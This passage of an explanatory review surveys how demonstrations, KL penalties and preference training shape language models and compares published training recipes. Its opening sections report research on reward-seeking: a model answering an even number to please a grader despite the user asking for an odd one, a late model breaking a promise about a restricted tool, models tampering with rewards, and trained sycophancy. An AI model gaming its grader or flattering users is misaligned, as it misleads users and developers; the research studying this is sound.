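By 2026, much of the concern had shifted from flaws in a particular reward model to models that reason about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of an OpenAI training run. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

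To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards a certain coding style and that its developers prefer the opposite style, while the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is the percentage of programs in which the first copy uses the style minus the percentage for the second. If those figures were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. Because the grader and the developers favor opposite styles, a model that followed only its developers' preferences would show a negative gap.

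They applied the test to several stages of a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In one honesty test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about which outcome the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but affected the early version much less.

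These results show that more reinforcement learning can move a model away from what its developers want. They don't show that closer ties to human examples would have prevented this, because the experiment varied the amount of training, not the strength of any KL penalty or imitation term. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji ran a similar test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the different result to Olmo's earlier SFT.

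Demonstrations might also help by making exploits rare before reinforcement learning begins. The evidence on this comes mostly from simplified models. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a learner chooses among several good and bad answers and learns from a grader that makes mistakes. If the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones, the bad answers disappear, and the good answer that was most likely at the start becomes dominant. In that case, SFT could determine which of several acceptable strategies the learner ends up using. But if the grader passes bad answers more often, a bad answer almost surely becomes dominant. This would happen with a grader that passes 95% of exploits and 60% of honest attempts, and good demonstrations would only delay it.

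*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking. In its toy model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates, but with enough variety it always does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. In the experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models placed in four kinds of flawed environment, including one where they could tamper with the reward, often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

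Staying close to the starting model can also reduce forgetting, a benefit unrelated to reward hacking. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own samples, makes it forget less. But the starting model may not be close to human text. If it no longer writes like its demonstrators, an imitation term on their answers pulls it away from its current behavior, and the developer has to choose between staying close to the model and staying close to the human examples.

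### Copying people's faults

The quantilizer's guarantee is limited by the quality of the behaviour it starts from. If writers assume that a nurse is a woman in nine answers out of ten, a perfect imitator will do so equally often. Ye and colleagues' experiments showed that a strong learner can avoid copying some of its demonstrator's errors, but mainly those without a pattern, whereas bias and flattery are systematic.

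To validate their test, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make three versions of a 120-billion-parameter open model, one sycophantic towards users, one towards the grader and one towards OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version consistently sided with the party it had learned to please. A model can therefore learn to favour the grader from examples alone, without reinforcement learning. But the researchers chose the training text to produce this result, so the experiment doesn't measure how much flattery ordinary human demonstrations teach.

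Later training may amplify a fault that a model learned from SFT. In a toy model from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, behaviour that is already common before reinforcement learning can become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a related idea on school mathematics by tracking a few features of a model's internal activity over 20 steps of training. A feature's initial correlation with reward tended to predict whether it grew or shrank. If answers that flatter the user also happen to be correct slightly more often, flattery can become more common even though it did not contribute to the reward.

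Whether a KL penalty limits such a fault depends on what the judges think of it. Suppose the demonstrators go along with a user's false claim 40% of the time, and the SFT model learned to do the same. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the trained model goes along with it this often:

| Learned reward | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point higher for correcting the user | 20% | under 0.01% |
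| Half a point higher for agreeing | 52% | 99% |

In the first row, the judges know better than the writers, and a strong penalty preserves a fault that comparisons would have removed. In the second row, the judges like flattery, and the same penalty keeps it from dominating the model's answers, though the model still ends up worse than the people it copied.

Staying close to approved outputs offers no such protection in the second row, because the judges who like flattery also choose the text to copy. The guarantee for Regularized Preference Optimization also doesn't protect against faulty responses that judges approved. Of the three kinds of closeness, only the two based on human writing provide evidence independent of the judges, and that evidence is useful only where the writers don't share the judges' weakness. A developer can look for shared weaknesses before training by having careful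 reviewers check a sample of both the demonstrations and the chosen responses for the same faults. If a fault is common in the demonstrations but rare in the chosen responses, the penalty is limiting the model's improvement and $\beta$ should be lower. If the fault is common in both, changing $\beta$ won't remove it, and the developer needs better text or better judges.

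## What published training recipes do

Companies that release a model sometimes publish a report on how they trained it. These reports show what a developer chose, but usually not why the model turned out well, because developers tend to change the data, the model and the training method together and write up the recipe they kept. Cost and deadlines also affect which recipe they choose. If nobody trained a second model without the demonstrations, a good result shows only that the demonstrations didn't prevent it. Readers can still use the reports to trace who wrote the demonstrations and at what stage of training the developer used them, and a few reports give scores for each stage.

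### Two starting points in 2022

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers for 16 passes. Loss on held-out demonstrations indicated overfitting after one pass, but further passes still raised the model's scores from human raters and from a reward model trained on the rankings. The team chose the final supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model by its reward-model score, so even the model trained only on demonstrations was selected using comparisons.

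Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model 73.4% of the time, which measures what the later training added. The researchers also tested a different source of demonstrations by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two public collections of language tasks. Those models beat the SFT model only 30% and 27% of the time. A small set of answers to the kinds of requests customers sent therefore worked better than a far larger set of poorly matched examples. Neither test shows how InstructGPT would have done without any demonstrations.

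The imitation term in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning trained the model to imitate pretraining text, not the labelers' answers. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term greatly reduced those declines and hardly changed how much labelers preferred the model's answers. After SFT, the labelers' answers affected training mainly through the starting model and the KL penalty.

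Anthropic used almost no written demonstrations. For their 2021 work, two of Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all. A model that reads this prompt before a user's question tends to answer in the same manner, but it has to read the prompt every time. Context distillation removes that need by training a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt:

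$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid C,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of conversations, $x$ is the text that follows, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. This method worked better than fine-tuning on the conversations themselves. The prompt contained no refusals of dangerous requests, yet models given it often avoided harmful behaviour, so they must have drawn on what they had learned in pretraining. Askell and colleagues doubted that a prompt alone could take a model beyond the performance shown in its training data.

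Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started from a distilled model and did the rest of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on human comparisons. They updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new judgments. The model saw only a handful of written conversations in fine-tuning. For comparison, they hired professional writers to compose conversations with a high-quality assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to real tasks.

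### Llama 2 shifts the effort to comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that many people on Meta's team initially preferred demonstrations, because each one carries more information than a comparison, and explains why they changed their minds. The team began with public instruction data, but got notably better results after setting aside millions of outside examples and using a few thousand careful ones it had commissioned. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, it found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'.

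Meta therefore put more of its annotation effort into comparisons and collected about 1.4 million, or 51 per demonstration. InstructGPT's rankings had provided at least 15 comparisons per demonstration.

Meta gives two reasons. First, annotators write in very different ways, and an SFT model learns their poor answers along with their good ones, but they are arguably more consistent when comparing two answers. Second, people can recognise better answers than they could write. Meta concluded that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators caps an SFT model's performance.

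This is too strong as a general rule, since SFT models outperformed their demonstrators in all four of Ye and colleagues' simulated settings. Meta's evidence is also indirect. Meta didn't publish a win rate for the hand check, and it didn't test how a model would compare if the same money had gone to more demonstrations.

Meta also continued to train by imitation. Early versions of its chat model used rejection sampling, in which the model learns to copy whichever of its own answers the reward model scores highest. Only later versions added reinforcement learning.

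Copying only recent answers caused some forgetting. Meta's third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

### Llama 3 copies its own best answers

A year later, model-written answers made up most of Meta's SFT data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT followed by DPO. For each prompt, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model trained on human comparisons selected one as the SFT target. As the targets improved from round to round, so did the SFT model that DPO started from. This avoids much of the drawback of using a reference model fitted to old human examples.

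People still wrote small amounts of the data. For example, human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data. Meta sometimes chose model-written text for reasons other than quality. It used models for tasks involving long documents because people find reading and annotating them tedious. The shift to model-written text therefore doesn't by itself prove that people write worse answers.

Annotators also edited some of the chosen responses or told the model how to improve them. Meta ranked the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one third. Editing may suit a model that already writes well, because the annotator only has to improve its better answer instead of writing one from scratch.

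During DPO with $\beta=0.1$, Meta added an NLL loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the format of the answers and prevent likelihood displacement. Meta doesn't specify whether this loss sums or averages over tokens. The compared responses averaged 284 tokens, so the imitation part of the gradient would start out four times as strong as the preference part with a sum, but only about a seventieth as strong with an average.

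For stability, Meta also left special formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. When they were included, the model could repeat its endings or stop abruptly. Meta suspects this happened because the chosen and rejected responses share these tokens, so the loss pushes the probability of the same token both up and down.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) also combines DPO with an imitation term, weighted at 1, to train an eight-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. Its developers applied the term only to chosen responses, to avoid reinforcing poor ones. They tested weights of 0.5 and 1 but not zero, so the search couldn't show whether the term helped.

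The most informative experiment in the Llama 3 report concerns the source of the demonstrations. Meta's models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly at coding when they trained on data from a larger model. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had no larger Llama to copy, and training it on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

Meta solved this by running the code. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, then revised the solution or the tests if anything failed, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but were later corrected. The text still came from the model, but the checks added information that the model's answers lacked. Ye and colleagues likewise found that replacing demonstrations with a model's answers made results worse when no judge was used.

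Strict filtering can hurt performance. For other coding data, Meta initially kept only answers that a model judge gave a perfect score. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this removed too many of the hardest prompts, so Meta revised answers to some of those prompts until they met the standard.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained without SFT. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) bases this decision on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. Written solutions often omit the steps where a person checks their work or changes course, so a model that copies them doesn't learn to do either.

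DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a pretrained model and learned from questions with checkable answers. For each question it wrote 16 answers. A program gave reward for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scored each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

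Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. The correct ones get a score of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, none scores higher than the others, so the method needs a base model that sometimes answers correctly.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained it without demonstrations. The KL penalty didn't keep the model close to how it had started either, because the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

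R1-Zero shows that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason without a separate SFT stage. However, its pretraining data already contained many worked solutions. The data included a great deal of human-written mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Adding a few thousand examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand examples, which it calls cold-start data. The reasoning in these examples came mostly from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek kept solutions that were readable and had correct final answers. People contributed mainly to the style. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning to sound natural and conversational, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results.

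DeepSeek says it used cold-start data mostly to make the product pleasant to use. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes a second reason to the company, which is that cold-start data led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The published scores support this second reason for some skills but not others. After the cold start, R1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, a larger round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The table shows selected scores, mostly percentages of correct answers. The last row is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

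| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
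| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training the pretrained model to imitate a few thousand solutions raised its AIME score from about 16% to 59%. That is roughly 70% of the gain R1-Zero had made through reinforcement learning, for a tiny fraction of the effort. However, the method depended on solutions that R1-Zero had already found.

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 after its reasoning stage comes closest to testing the cold start, since both were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. R1 at that stage, which had first been trained on demonstrations, was far better at following instructions and clearly better at programming, but worse at mathematics and science. Even the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA.

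Other differences in training complicate the comparison, though. R1 also received a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests. From step 8,200 onwards, R1-Zero's answers could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and its scores jumped at that point. The limit in this stage of R1 was 32,768 tokens. The tests are also small. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about one problem.

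The result therefore gives weak support to DeepSeek's view that demonstrations can restrict reasoning. It also provides little evidence about human reasoning in particular, because the demonstrations were edited versions of R1-Zero's reasoning. For mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues' cold-start experiments are evidence against DeepSeek's view, though they used much smaller models and a fixed set of pairs.

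In its second round of SFT, R1 again learned mainly from model-written text. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), about 600,000 examples were correct answers sampled from R1's latest checkpoint. Another 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and role-play, and came from DeepSeek's earlier V3 model or its SFT data.

### A checker is not a judge

R1's reasoning rewards came from programs that compared a final answer with a known one or ran code against tests. These programs are just as reliable when the model's solution is beyond what any person could write, while human judges and reward models fitted to their judgments become less reliable. So although R1's success is sometimes taken as evidence that demonstrations are obsolete, it isn't evidence of how well comparisons would work in their place.

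DeepSeek used comparisons much more cautiously. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3, rather than people, compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the whole dataset. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe.

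In that final round, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 25 points and AIME accuracy by less than two points. The score on ArenaHard, another chat test, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Some of that gain may come from similar judging in training and testing rather than from better answers, because V3 had used ArenaHard's format for its verdicts and a language model also judges the test.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't easily determine whether they were correct. For tasks without a reliable reward, it had people write supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It therefore relied most on human demonstrations where it couldn't check answers. Because this choice was based on the quality of the reward, it would make sense even when the model already writes better than the annotators, as long as the judges are even less reliable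 than the annotators.

### Recipes since then

Most open recipes now combine several stages. Zhao and colleagues describe a move from simple instruction tuning to pipelines that mix SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and copying from teacher models. Jiang and colleagues found the same trend in applied studies from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, researchers also relied less on commercial models to label their data and more on text generated by open-weight models.

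The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, from late 2024, used SFT on a mixture of human and model-written answers, then DPO on pairs of answers judged by GPT-4o, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Its successor, Olmo 3, kept the stages in the same order but built its preference pairs by matching answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one, following the delta learning results.

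Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) with an imitation loss on hand-picked examples during reinforcement learning, to stop the model from forgetting them. This loss is part of the objective, like InstructGPT's pretraining term, but it trains the model to copy selected answers. The selection matters because outdated examples could hold the model back, as they did in Enduro.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes applying DPO to the SFT versions of two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The preference data include about 18,000 pairs from the Magpie dataset and over 13,000 from one named after the model WizardLM 8x22B, which suggests that models wrote much of the underlying text.

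LLM-jp-4's developers set $\beta$ to 0.5 and summed log-probabilities over the whole response. At that setting, the ideal DPO solution multiplies an answer's odds by about 7 for a one-point lead in reward, compared with about 22,000 at Llama 3's setting of 0.1. LLM-jp-4 therefore stays much closer to its SFT model, which makes the quality of the SFT data more important.

| Model | Date | Who wrote the demonstrations | Where they enter | Later training signal |
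| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Contractors | SFT | Human rankings |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | Two researchers | Context distillation | Human comparisons |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Annotators, later the model | SFT and rejection sampling | Human comparisons |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Mostly models | SFT in every round, NLL loss in DPO | Human comparisons |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | People and models | SFT | Model-judged comparisons, then checkable rewards |
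| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | No separate demonstrations | – | Checkable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Mostly models, with human editing | SFT, twice | Checkable rewards, with model-judged comparisons at the end |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Mostly models | SFT, and an imitation loss during reinforcement learning | Checkable rewards and model judgments |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Mostly models | SFT | Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, then reinforcement learning |
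| LLM-jp-4 | 2026 | Probably models | SFT | DPO on preference pairs |

Almost all of these developers kept a stage in which the model learns to copy example answers, but the source of those answers changed. Between 2022 and 2024, answers that a reward model had selected replaced most of the human writing. By 2025, people were mainly editing, checking and choosing model-written text. Models could have become better writers than annotators, or model-written text could merely have been cheaper, and we can't tell which from the recipes.

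A version of R1's cold start could help do so. A developer would collect human-written and model-written solutions to the same few thousand problems, fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each set, and give both copies identical reinforcement learning. If the copy that began with human solutions caught up with the other, the quality of those solutions would matter little for tasks with a reliable checker. Repeating the experiment with essays and human judges would test the harder case, in which the reward may not correct what the model learned from its first examples.
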